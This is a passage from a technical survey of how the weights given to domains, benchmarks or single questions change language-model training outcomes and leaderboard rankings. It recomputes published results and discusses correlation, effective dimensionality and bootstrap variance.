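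They tried this on a collection of text with 22 domains, using small models of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion. The new weights raised the large model's average accuracy on five tasks by 6.5 percentage points over the collection's default weights, and it reached the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Perplexity fell in all 22 domains, including those whose share had shrunk, such as Wikipedia, whose share fell from 9.2% to 7.0%. The new model therefore has a lower average loss than the default model under any test mixture of these domains. However, when the small and large models both had 1 billion parameters, the new weights improved only 19 of the 22 domains, so a test concentrated on the other three would favour the default.

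*MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training on one well-chosen mixture minimizes the loss in the worst domain. Let $V(p)$ be the lowest average loss that any model can reach on mixture $p$, and let $p^*$ be the mixture where $V$ is highest. Moving a little weight from one domain to another changes $V$ in proportion to the difference between the best model's losses in the two domains. At $p^*$ no such move can raise $V$, so the best model has the same loss in every domain with any weight, and no higher loss in the rest. Its worst-case loss is therefore $V(p^*)$. Any other model has an average loss of at least $V(p^*)$ on that mixture, so its loss in its worst domain is at least as high.

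The proof assumes a model flexible enough to fit any mixture as well as possible, and the method for finding $p^*$ applies to log loss and squared error. Thudi and Maddison tested the method with small language models on artificial sequences and with decision trees on tabular data, but not on natural language.

Some current methods aim for a good average instead of a good worst case. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray et al., 2026) describes the approach behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The method trains many small models on different mixtures, fits formulas that predict performance on each test task from each domain's share of the training data, and chooses the shares with the best predicted average. For models with 1 billion parameters, a version that reuses parts of earlier mixtures improved the average by 11.6% over natural proportions, in which each domain's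 share matches its size.

That average weights 52 tasks equally, counting each programming language and each MMLU subset as a separate task. The test mixture is therefore part of the training method, because different weights on the tasks could lead the program to choose different training data.

### Nine training methods under two summaries

*DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods and also varies the test mixture. It studies a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes successful answers more likely. The 15,000 training problems are split equally among maths, logic and science. The methods differ in which answers the model learns from, how strongly it learns from each, or which domains the next problems come from.

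To compare test mixtures, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in nine configurations with three seeds each. They summarized the same results in four ways. The domain-balanced summary averages the scores on 12 benchmarks within each domain (maths, logic and science), then averages the three domain scores. The maths-heavy summary averages five maths benchmarks and one science benchmark, with no logic benchmarks.

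| Summary | Weight on maths / logic / science | Rank correlation with domain-balanced | Highest minus lowest configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-balanced, 12 benchmarks | 33% / 33% / 33% | 1.00 | 3.31 points |
| Equal benchmarks, 12 benchmarks | 42% / 33% / 25% | 0.88 | 2.79 points |
| Question-weighted, 12 benchmarks | Set by question counts | 0.88 | 2.17 points |
| Maths-heavy, 6 benchmarks | 83% / 0% / 17% | −0.33 | 0.90 points |

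The top two methods differ between the maths-heavy and domain-balanced summaries. Liang and colleagues also report a Kendall's tau of −0.28 between these rankings, so about 23 of the 36 pairs of configurations change order. With only nine configurations, two unrelated rankings would often have a correlation as far from zero as −0.33. The result is therefore better evidence that the summaries don't agree than that they favour opposite methods.

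The nine configurations are within 0.90 points of each other on the maths-heavy summary but up to 3.31 points apart on the domain-balanced one, so an evaluator who used only the maths-heavy summary would conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

Changing the weights had much less effect when all 12 benchmarks were kept. Both alternative averages correlate at 0.88 with the domain-balanced ranking, and leaving out any one benchmark gives correlations from 0.78 to 0.98. Liang and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes more from the missing logic domain than from small changes in weight.

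Science must explain part of the difference between the two summaries' rankings. One of the two leaders under the maths-heavy summary, a method that gives extra weight to answers with middling rewards, has the highest logic score and the lowest science score of all nine configurations. Restoring the logic benchmarks can only help it against the others, and the maths benchmarks are the same in both summaries, so only science can explain why it falls behind the two leaders of the domain-balanced summary. The maths-heavy summary drops two of the three science benchmarks and halves the domain's weight. A summary that restored only the logic benchmarks would separate the effect of logic from that of science.

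The rankings of the methods may also change if the experiments are repeated. In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues used 12 seeds and the base version of the model, before its fine-tuning as an assistant. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the domain-balanced score from 42.01 to 49.77. None of the eight methods that select or reweight answers clearly differed from it, as the 95% confidence interval for each difference included zero. The method that led after three seeds fell below ordinary training after 12. The two summaries disagree about the nine configurations above, but each configuration was run with only three seeds, so another set of runs could produce a different winner under either summary.

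Three more methods in that experiment adjust the shares of maths, logic and science in the training mixture as training proceeds. Their domain-balanced scores were 0.16 to 0.61 points above the fixed equal mixture's, and again every interval included zero. In the published benchmark means, the method with the largest gain is 1.6 points better than the fixed mixture in logic and 0.6 better in science, but 0.3 worse in maths. When the six maths-heavy benchmarks are averaged instead, it scores 0.46 points below the fixed mixture. So the test mixture can determine whether a training method appears to help or hurt.

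### Summaries of large and small collections of meetings

Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) found a larger training effect, with the same dependence on the average, in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, a study of meeting summaries. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, another open model, on five collections of English transcripts. In the natural mixture, two of the collections, parliamentary debates and municipal meetings, make up about 95% of the training text. In the balanced mixture, each collection makes up 20%.

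Both versions had the same number of tokens, from 2 million to 32 million, so the amount of text can't explain the difference between them. At the largest size, however, the balanced version has to repeat the smallest collection about 11 times to fill its share, so it differs from the natural version in repetition as well as in proportions.

The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how much the wording of a model's summary overlaps with a human reference after the model has trained on 32 million tokens. Each test meeting counts as one question.

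| Collection | Test meetings | Weight, question-weighted | Balanced minus natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design meetings | 20 | 1.7% | +0.102 |
| Academic meetings | 6 | 0.5% | +0.164 |
| Technical project meetings | 38 | 3.3% | +0.163 |
| Parliamentary debates | 242 | 20.7% | +0.013 |
| Municipal meetings | 862 | 73.8% | −0.046 |

Balanced training scores higher than training on natural proportions on the equal-domain average (0.500 to 0.421) but lower on the question-weighted average (0.615 to 0.637). Balanced training is ahead in four of the five collections, but the fifth, municipal meetings, holds almost three quarters of the test meetings. The two training mixtures would tie if municipal meetings made up about 71% of the test and the other four collections split the rest equally.

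Sood and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more seeds. At 8 million and 32 million tokens, the two averages again favoured different training mixtures on all five automatic measures. At 2 million tokens, the equal-domain averages were indistinguishable. The small gap in parliamentary debates was within the variation between seeds. A smaller model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B, also did better with balanced training in the three small collections and worse in the two large ones.

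Another approach was to train a separate version of the model for each collection. Of the three approaches, these five versions have the highest question-weighted average, 0.647, and the lowest equal-domain average, 0.397. Based on these results, a city government and a company that holds design meetings could reasonably choose different systems.

Whether training data is balanced also depends on whether it is measured in meetings or tokens. When Sood and colleagues took 43 meetings from each collection, academic meetings supplied 578,000 tokens in one sample and municipal meetings only 137,000, because academic meetings are much longer. The score for municipal meetings averaged 0.505, compared with 0.562 when every collection had about 400,000 tokens.

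### German against English

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained models from scratch at Apple on a limited supply of German text mixed with practically unlimited English, trying many shares of German. For each model size and supply of German, they took the version that best predicted new German text and tested it on seven benchmarks in both languages.

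| Model size | Distinct German tokens | German average | English average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 million parameters | 50 million | 37.2 | 43.7 |
| 101 million parameters | 1 billion | 38.6 | 39.7 |
| 539 million parameters | 50 million | 38.8 | 51.3 |
| 539 million parameters | 1 billion | 42.6 | 48.6 |

Training on more German text raised the German average and lowered the English one at both model sizes. The smaller model gained 1.4 points in German and lost 4.0 in English, so the extra German text improves its overall score only if German makes up more than 74% of the test. The larger model gained 3.8 points in German and lost 2.7 in English, which puts its break-even point at about 42%. On a test that weights the two languages equally, the extra German text therefore lowers the smaller model's score and raises the larger model's.

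The causes are less clear than in the meeting study because the amount of distinct German text and the German share of training change together. Having more distinct text to learn from could explain much of the German gain. A larger supply of German also allows a higher German share before repetition becomes harmful, which leaves less training on English. Sedova and colleagues attribute the English loss to this higher share. The German averages probably understate how much the models differ in German, because they include two multiple-choice benchmarks on which every model scored close to random guessing.

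### Model size and the cost of repeated runs

The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it is uncertain whether the same training mixtures would suit much larger models. Chen and colleagues tested a smaller increase in size by training small models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. The mixtures ranked similarly at both sizes when the small models had at least 15 million parameters, with rank correlations above 0.89. The correlation was 0.73 when the small models had 1 million parameters.

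The best proportions may be less stable than the direction of an effect. When Xie, Pham and colleagues used small models of 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, their method favoured a different collection of web text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the resulting domain weights still had lower perplexity in all 22 domains than one trained with the default weights, but its average perplexity was higher than with the weights from the 280-million-parameter models.

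Repeating training runs takes a lot of compute. In Sedova and colleagues' study, one run took about 40 hours on a single graphics processor for the smallest model and 600 hours for the 539-million-parameter one. Their more than 2,000 runs covered different mixtures, languages and model sizes, and they report no repeated seeds for the German and English scores. Liang and colleagues repeated their main comparison with 12 seeds for each of 13 configurations, which took 156 runs at a single model size.

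## Published results recomputed with other domain weights

Several research groups have recalculated published results with other domain weights, keeping the models and their answers the same. Some found that modest changes in the weights often put a different model first, while others found that the ranking hardly changed.

### One leaderboard under 10,000 sets of weights

The largest recalculation uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of freely downloadable models. Its second version averaged scores on six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), IFEval (following explicit instructions), MuSR (multi-step reasoning) and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), this version had scores for 4,576 models when it stopped taking submissions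 in March 2025. Its models are therefore far behind today's best.

Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of random weights from the symmetric Dirichlet distribution and checked how often the model that leads with equal weights lost first place. The table adds the standard deviation of each benchmark's weight around its average of 16.7%, calculated from the variance formula given earlier.

| $\alpha$ | Standard deviation of each weight | Draws in which the leader changes |
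|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 points | 63% |
| 1 | 14 points | 38% |
| 5 | 7 points | 19% |
| 10 | 5 points | 12% |

Even when most weights stay within about 5 points of equality, the leader changes in roughly one draw in eight. One reason is that the leader ranks 441st on MATH, so any mixture with enough mathematics puts another model ahead. But only 23 models, or 0.5% of the table, ever reach first place at $\alpha = 1$. A change of leader is also a strict test of stability, because losing first place by a hundredth of a point counts the same as losing it by five points.

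Sha and Zhao then removed MMLU-Pro, which raised the weight of each remaining benchmark from one sixth to one fifth. The leader fell to fourth, and a variant of Qwen2.5-72B took first place. The ranking as a whole changed little. Its Kendall's tau with the original was 0.946, so about 2.7% of model pairs, or some 280,000, changed order. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

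Removing more benchmarks changed the ranking more. When Sha and Zhao kept only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which they chose for their small overlap, tau fell to 0.837 and five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten. Among all sets of four benchmarks, tau ranged from 0.764 to 0.943. Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because they measure the effect of removing benchmarks mostly by tau and the effect of reweighting by changes in which model ranks first. However, the training study by Liang and colleagues is consistent with their conclusion, since its rankings diverged most when a summary left out logic altogether.

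### Effective dimensionality

MMLU-Pro looked like the safest benchmark to remove, because its scores have a rank correlation of 0.96 with those on BBH. Sha and Zhao measure this kind of overlap with effective dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent scores a set of benchmarks provides. To calculate it, an analyst subtracts each benchmark's average across models and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one of several uncorrelated directions. Then

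$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

ED is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 6 if six directions share it equally. It is 1.66 for the leaderboard's six benchmarks and between 1.49 and 2.20 in seven subsets of the models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reaches a similar result by factor analysis, a method for identifying a few hidden traits behind many scores. The paper reports one general ability behind all six benchmarks, plus smaller links between particular pairs.

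The formula becomes simpler when all $K$ benchmarks have the same spread across models. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to $K$, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations. If $q$ is the average squared correlation between two different benchmarks,

$$\text{ED} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,q}$$

MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects have an average correlation of 0.95, which gives the ED of 1.1 that Sha and Zhao report. Six benchmarks with equal spreads would have an ED of 1.66 if their typical correlation were about 0.72.

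Because the correlations are squared, a low ED does not always mean a stable ranking. Two benchmarks with a correlation of −0.96 rank models in nearly opposite orders, yet they have the same ED as two with a correlation of 0.96. This doesn't affect the full leaderboard, where all 15 pairs of benchmarks correlate positively. But MATH and MuSR correlate negatively in a selected group of 188 models, as noted earlier.

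ED also depends on which models are in the table. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by overall score and calculated ED for 500 at a time. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose to 2.52 among the strongest, perhaps because their developers emphasized different skills. This helps explain how removing a nearly redundant benchmark could change which model ranked first. As with the MMLU subjects, a high correlation across models of very different strength is weak evidence that two benchmarks will rank close competitors the same way, and small disagreements between BBH and MMLU-Pro can decide which of the strongest models comes first.

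### The effect of each benchmark's spread

Even with equal weights, a benchmark has more influence if the models' scores on it are widely spread. Sha and Zhao used the leaderboard's normalized scores and describe no further rescaling before they applied the weights. Hugging Face explains in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that the normalization sets random guessing to 0 and keeps the maximum possible score at the top of the scale. On a four-choice test, a raw score of 40% becomes 20, and a 3-point gap between raw scores becomes 4 points.

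This removes the points that a model can earn by guessing, but it doesn't equalize the spreads. The 38% figure therefore applies to the leaderboard's own scale, and equalizing the spreads first could raise or lower it. ED also depends on the spreads. Two uncorrelated benchmarks with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points have an ED of 1.47, although they provide two independent scores. Sha and Zhao repeated the analysis of 500 models at a time with equal spreads, and the fall in ED from weaker to stronger models became clearer.

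Whether to equalize the spreads depends on the purpose of the score. If an evaluator wants the percentage of users' questions that a model will answer correctly, the domain scores should stay in percentage points, because a domain where models differ widely matters more to the result. If the benchmarks use unrelated units, the evaluator has to convert them to a common scale. The usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, but this makes each benchmark's influence depend on the other models in the table, so adding a few weak models can change the order of two strong ones.

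Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, address both scale and redundancy. For each benchmark they fit an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general ability to its expected score:

$$f_i(\theta) = \Phi\big(a_i(\theta - b_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $a_i$ sets how sharply scores rise with ability, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The curve is flat at both ends, so a small score gap near the top of an easy test can reflect as large a difference in ability as a large score gap in the middle of a harder one. Lin and Lin then reduce the weight of benchmarks whose written descriptions resemble many others. Two benchmarks with identical descriptions, and no others close to them, each get half the usual weight.

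One method reduces the weight of benchmarks with similar descriptions. To test it, researchers listed some benchmarks more than once in a table of 354 model configurations. The duplicates moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking when every listing had equal weight, compared with 0.63 under the reduced weights. The reduced weights made rankings less sensitive to duplicates, but did not predict rankings on unseen benchmarks noticeably better than equal weights did. Benchmarks with similar descriptions don't always produce similar scores, so the method may reduce the weight of a benchmark that measures something new.

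### Ten agents in four domains

Reweighting the domains in *Dual Exam* (2026) leaves the leader in first place but changes the order behind it. The paper tests ten agents (language models set up to carry out tasks by taking actions) on 1,088 items in four domains. Its main index weights every item equally, so nearly half of the score comes from physical tasks such as finding routes. The domain scores below are averages of the published category scores.

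| Domain | Items | Share of index | GPT 6 Astra | GPT 5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 524 | 48.2% | 34.6 | 23.3 | 14.9 |
| Digital | 255 | 23.4% | 26.0 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| Social | 200 | 18.4% | 18.8 | 13.6 | 22.7 |
| Scientific | 109 | 10.0% | 50.6 | 42.2 | 44.0 |
| Question-weighted average | | | 31.3 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Equal-domain average | | | 32.5 | 22.7 | 23.2 |

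When the domains are weighted equally, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash moves from sixth to second. It is weak in the physical domain, whose weight falls by almost half, and strong in the scientific domain, whose weight rises by a factor of 2.5. Among the ten agents, 7 of the 45 pairs change order.

GPT 6 Astra stays first by more than 9 points, but it could lose its lead under some mixtures because four other agents beat it in the social domain. Gemini 3.6 Flash would catch up first. Starting from equal domain weights, this would require raising the social share from 25% to about 64%, at the expense of scientific and digital tasks. Few evaluators would choose such a mixture, so GPT 6 Astra's first place holds for most practical purposes.

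DeepSeek's second place is much less secure. It leads GPT 5.6 Sol by only 0.4 points, and the lead comes largely from one category of 56 items about managing water, soil and climate. DeepSeek scored 43.9 there, while the other nine agents scored between 8.3 and 12.9. If it had scored 12.9, it would rank fourth with domains weighted equally. The 56 items come from 11 templates, so they provide less evidence than 56 independent items would. *Dual Exam* warns that the rank changes don't establish statistically significant differences.

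### Rankings that changed little

In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU under three target mixtures and found the same order each time. He used the public PromptEval data, which record whether each model answered each MMLU question correctly under 100 prompt templates. The three mixtures were: equal weight for each of the 57 subjects, equal weight for each question, and a mixture that doubles the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects.

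The ranking was the same under all three mixtures, but the scores changed. The leader, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 79.7 with equal subjects, 79.6 with equal questions and 77.6 with more science. The runner-up, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, lost even more with more science, which widened the gap between them from 9.8 points with equal subjects to 10.5. If an evaluator set a pass threshold of 78%, for example, Llama-3-70B-Instruct would pass under the first two mixtures but fail with more science.

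First-placed Llama-3-70B-Instruct beat second-placed Mixtral in all 57 subjects, by between 0.3 and 31.6 points, so it would stay ahead of Mixtral under any subject weights, not just the three mixtures tested. The lower rankings depend more on Hait's choice of mixtures, which he describes as "deliberately close perturbations" of one benchmark. If the science mixture starts from equal subject weights, it raises the science share from 40% to 57.5%. The published averages then imply that Mixtral leads third-placed Falcon-180B by about 4 points in the science subjects but by only half a point in the rest. A mixture concentrated on a few of the non-science subjects might well put Falcon-180B ahead of Mixtral.

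In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) test whether language models can tell how urgently a patient needs care, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department. They scored 12 models on 527 clear cases from five sources, then removed one source at a time. They report that the ranking stayed mostly stable, with a few large moves.

| Change to the test | Kendall's tau with the original ranking | Largest move |
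|---|---|---|
| Remove HealthBench (250 cases) | 0.848 | 3 places |
| Remove PMR-Reddit (180 cases) | 0.758 | 5 places |
| Remove any one of the three smaller sources | 0.970 | 1 place |
| Weight the four urgency levels equally | 0.818 | 3 places |

Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last in every recomputation. Removing a source changed individual scores by up to 13.5 points. Weighting the four levels equally lowered every model's score, because emergencies make up half of the clear cases and the models generally handle them well.

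GPT-5-mini made the largest move, dropping from third to eighth when Linzmayer and colleagues removed PMR-Reddit, a set of patients' messages from an online forum. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 78.0% to about 77.8%, but several competitors had done badly on the forum messages, so their scores rose when these were removed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, rose from 70.8% to about 79.6%. After the change, third and eighth place were only about 3 points apart.

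HealthBench has more cases than PMR-Reddit, but removing it changes the ranking less because, here too, the spread of the models' scores matters. Their standard deviation is about 14 points on PMR-Reddit and 9 on HealthBench. Multiplying each figure by the source's share of the cases gives 4.8 points for PMR-Reddit and 4.0 for HealthBench, so PMR-Reddit has more influence on the ranking.

Linzmayer and colleagues did not try equal weights for the five sources, but their published scores are enough to calculate the result. GPT-4.1 rises from fifth to second, Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from second to fifth, and 7 of the 66 pairs of models change order. The models in second to fifth place are within about 1.3 points of each other. Since the smallest source has only 19 cases, one more correct answer in it adds 1.1 points to a model's average, so a couple of answers could change the order of these four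 models.

Rankings on two professional benchmarks also change little when the weights change. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) combines many existing benchmarks into scores for areas of banking. It compares four ways of weighting the benchmarks, and every pair of the resulting rankings has a correlation above 0.90. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tests agents on investment banking work and scores them against lists of criteria. Tripling the weight of one category of criteria at a time moved no model by more than one place. Those categories are aspects of the same piece of work, so their scores may rise and fall together more than scores in separate domains do.

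### Why some rankings are more stable

The correlation between domain scores accounts for much of the contrast. If the models that do well in one domain also do well in the others, moving weight between domains makes little difference to their order. Suppose that all domains have the same spread across models and that every pair has the correlation $\rho$. The correlation between the models' overall scores at mixtures $w$ and $v$ is then

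$$r = \frac{\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sqrt{\big(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_k w_k^2\big)\big(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_k v_k^2\big)}}$$

If the scores also follow a joint normal distribution, the share of pairs that change order is $\arccos(r)/\pi$. The table shows the results of both formulas for the two mixtures that differ most in the invented example from the start. One is 60% maths, 20% code and 20% law, and the other is 20% maths, 40% code and 40% law.

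| Correlation between domains | Correlation between overall scores | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 13% |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 4% |

The published cases fit this pattern. Subject scores on MMLU have a median correlation of 0.916 in the large comparison by Xie, Xu and colleagues, and Hait's ranking did not change. In *AcuityBench*, scores on the two largest sources have a correlation of about 0.74 across the 12 models, and the ranking changed moderately. In *Dual Exam*, physical and social scores have a correlation of about −0.1 across the ten agents, which are too few to estimate it precisely, but it is clearly far below the level on MMLU.

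Whether first place changes depends on the size of the lead as well as the correlation between domains. GPT 6 Astra keeps first place in *Dual Exam* despite the weak correlation because it starts more than 10 points ahead. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the benchmarks correlate well overall, but there are thousands of models and the strongest score unevenly across benchmarks, so reweighting easily changes which model ranks first.

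### The objection that reversals are inevitable

A sceptic could say that these reversals show nothing specific about language models, because rankings based on any score made of several parts can change when the weights change.

A reversal is far from certain for a given pair of models, since one may lead in every domain. Sha and Zhao checked this on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, treating each software project as a domain. In 32% of pairs of agents, the agent with the lower overall score did better on at least one project. For the other 68%, no weights on the projects can change the order. The objection is right about large tables, however. With hundreds of models, there will almost certainly be some pairs in which each model leads in a different domain, so a few reversals mean very little.

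In a small domain, a few tasks can also make one agent appear much better than another. On one SWE-bench project, the agent ranked second overall scored 54.5% and the agent ranked third scored 77.3%. Those percentages match 12 and 17 correct answers out of 22, so the 23-point gap comes from five tasks.

In *ReLE*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the objection that reweighting can always change ranks. They accept this but reply that what matters is how much the ranks change. If one general ability determined every domain score, reasonable changes in the weights would hardly affect the order. Large changes in rank would then be evidence that models have different strengths.

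Their benchmark has 207,843 questions in Chinese, covering seven domains and 22 narrower capabilities, and they tested 304 models. They ranked the models under three sets of weights:

- **General:** 40% for language, 20% for reasoning and 10% for each other domain. These add up to 110% across seven domains, but dividing them all by 1.1 leaves the ranking unchanged.
- **Professional:** 60% for education, medicine, finance and law combined, and 40% for the rest.
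- **Reasoning:** 50% for reasoning and mathematics, 20% for agent tasks and 30% for the rest.

Fang and colleagues measured the largest difference between each model's ranks under the three sets of weights, which they call its rank stability amplitude. The average was 11.4 places. About 65% of models moved by at least 10 places and 23% by at least 20. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with the general weights and twelfth with the reasoning weights. On two older Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and CLUE, the same procedure gave averages between 3.8 and 6.1 places. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to the weak correlation among the 22 capabilities in *ReLE*, which averages 0.26, and argue that a single general ability dominates the older tests.

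Comparing the result with other benchmarks is the right way to answer the objection, because it gives a baseline for the 11.4 places. The comparison also uses the same models throughout, so the number of models can't explain the difference. But C-Eval and CLUE don't cover the same domains, and the "same" weights can't shift equal amounts between equally distinct subjects on all three tests. This may explain part of the difference.

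The movement is also small compared with what chance would produce. If the three rankings were unrelated, the average model's best and worst ranks would be about 152 places apart. Judging by *ReLE*'s published averages and standard deviations, about 13 models fall within each point of the overall score near the middle of the table, so a model can move 11 places when its score changes by less than one point relative to its neighbours.

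The reported correlation and movement are hard to reconcile. With a correlation of 0.26 between domains, the formula above predicts an average move of about 40 places between the general and reasoning weights alone. The seven domains should correlate more strongly than the 22 capabilities, because averaging several capabilities smooths out their differences, but even with a correlation of 0.6 the formula predicts a move of more than 20 places. The results therefore support the claim that *ReLE*'s rankings are less stable than those of the older tests, but not the broader conclusion that models are "highly specialized rather than generally superior".

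Fang and colleagues also tried to rule out noise. *ReLE* normally tests each model on a selection of the questions, so they scored 50 models on the full set and found that the models moved an average of 10.8 places. They conclude that about 95% of the movement reflects real differences in capability. This average is comparable with the 11.4 places among 304 models only if both come from the same set of ranks, because moving 10.8 places among 50 models would be a far larger change. Using every question also does not remove question sampling error, because the full set is itself a sample of the questions that could have been asked.

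A stricter test would compare the number of observed reversals with the number expected by chance. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) does this for individual questions instead of domains, using 1,000 random selections of matched questions as the baseline. Between 2.5% and 4.2% of comparisons between model families reversed, and on four of five benchmarks the reversals beyond those expected by chance were concentrated among near ties.

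## Published results recomputed with other weights on single questions

Domain weights can't reveal weaknesses that don't match the domain labels, so some researchers ignore the labels and change the weights of single questions.

### Failures that domain labels miss

In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined how 1,348 models answered 5,761 questions from BBH. One BBH task, Web of Lies, has 250 yes-or-no puzzles about who is telling the truth. The model BgGPT solved all 122 puzzles whose answer is yes and none of the 128 whose answer is no, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their scores on the task, 48.8% and 51.2%, make the models look similar, although they solved none of the same puzzles. The models would tie if 1.2 percentage points of the task's weight moved from the "no" puzzles to the "yes" puzzles.

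Models with similar totals across a whole benchmark can differ just as much on individual questions. In the same data, a small Phi model answers 3,253 questions correctly and a much larger DeepSeek model answers 3,239, but on 2,158 questions, more than a third of the test, exactly one of the two is right.

Part of this pattern may come from the scoring method. In a separate test of 18 models, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same and compared scoring the letter of each option with scoring its full text. Questions with the same correct answer behaved more alike under letter scoring.

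Questions that the same models fail can also come from different benchmarks. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) took 1,253 hard questions from six benchmarks and grouped them mainly by which of 18 models failed them. He reports that 86.7% of the groups contain questions from at least two benchmarks, for instance general knowledge and programming. However, the groups are poorly separated, with a silhouette score of 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. Twelve of the models also had no results on three of the benchmarks, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. This makes questions from those three benchmarks look alike, which could by itself produce some of the mixed groups.

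ANLI, a test of whether a statement follows from a passage, gives more direct evidence of why models get similar results on some questions. The people who wrote the questions recorded why they thought a model had got each one wrong. Ailem and colleagues found that models tended to give similar results on questions with similar explanations, but not on questions with similar wording. Several explanations concerned arithmetic, including one where the model had apparently failed to add up the games a tennis player lost in two sets. A label based on the passage's subject would put that question under sport.

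### Correlated questions and cluster weights

The ANLI finding comes from a wider study of question weights by Ailem and colleagues, who ran 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks, using between 1,005 and 1,221 test items per benchmark. The other three benchmarks were HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a description), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CNN/Daily Mail (summarizing news stories). The models date from the period of GPT-4 and Llama 2, so their rankings are now of historical interest.

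They first tested whether results on different questions are related. For each question, they listed which models got it right, then measured how similar the lists were for every pair of questions. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled each model's results among the questions, which keeps the model's overall score but breaks any link between questions. On the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, the distribution of similarities in the real data differed clearly from the shuffled one. For the news summaries, the average similarity was higher than in the shuffled data.

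Some of their other comparisons found no difference, but one of them could not have found one. It uses the share of models that have the same result on two questions, averaged over pairs of questions. That average depends only on how many questions each model gets right, and shuffling does not change those numbers.

The tests are also weaker evidence about weighting than they appear, because shuffling removes differences in difficulty as well as links between particular skills. Real benchmarks contain some questions that nearly every model gets right and others that nearly every model gets wrong, and this alone makes the real lists more alike than the shuffled ones. But if questions differed only in difficulty, a stronger model would have a better chance on every question, so changing the weights would not change the models' expected order.

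Ailem and colleagues then sorted the questions into clusters with similar results and recomputed the scores in three ways. One kept only the most typical question in each cluster. The other two kept every question, with one giving more weight to questions far from the typical one and the other to questions close to it. Some models moved by as many as 5 places in the ranking.

It is hard to say how many of these moves reflect real differences between models. Keeping one question per cluster makes the test shorter, which increases question sampling error, and Ailem and colleagues don't compare the moves with those from random selections of the same length. They also formed the clusters from the answers of the same models they ranked.

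### 100,000 random weightings

In their broadest test, Ailem and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of weights for each benchmark's questions, with every possible set equally likely. They report that a model's performance can change by up to 10% on the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers and by up to 3% on the news summaries. On ANLI, the top two models swapped ranks in about half of the draws.

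These figures mostly measure question sampling error, so they are weak evidence that scores depend heavily on the intended use. Drawing uniform random weights for the items in a sample is called the Bayesian bootstrap, which Rubin (1981) introduced in *The Bayesian Bootstrap* as a counterpart of the ordinary bootstrap. For a test of $n$ questions, the ordinary bootstrap repeatedly draws $n$ questions at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score to see how much it varies. Clyde and Lee, in *Bagging and the Bayesian Bootstrap*, note that both methods give each item the same average weight, $1/n$, and that the variance of the weights is $(n+1)/n$ times as large in the ordinary bootstrap. With 1,200 questions, the two variances differ by less than 0.1%.

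The size of the effect follows from the variance formula for Dirichlet weights, with each question as its own domain. If a model answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, its randomly weighted accuracy has a standard deviation of

$$\operatorname{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n+1}}$$

This is nearly equal to the usual standard error of an accuracy score, which has $n$ in place of $n+1$. For a model that gets half of 1,200 questions right, it is 1.44 percentage points. The weighted scores are close to normally distributed, and the most extreme of 100,000 normal draws usually lie about 4.4 standard deviations from the mean. The lowest and highest scores should therefore be about 6 points below and above the equal-weight score.

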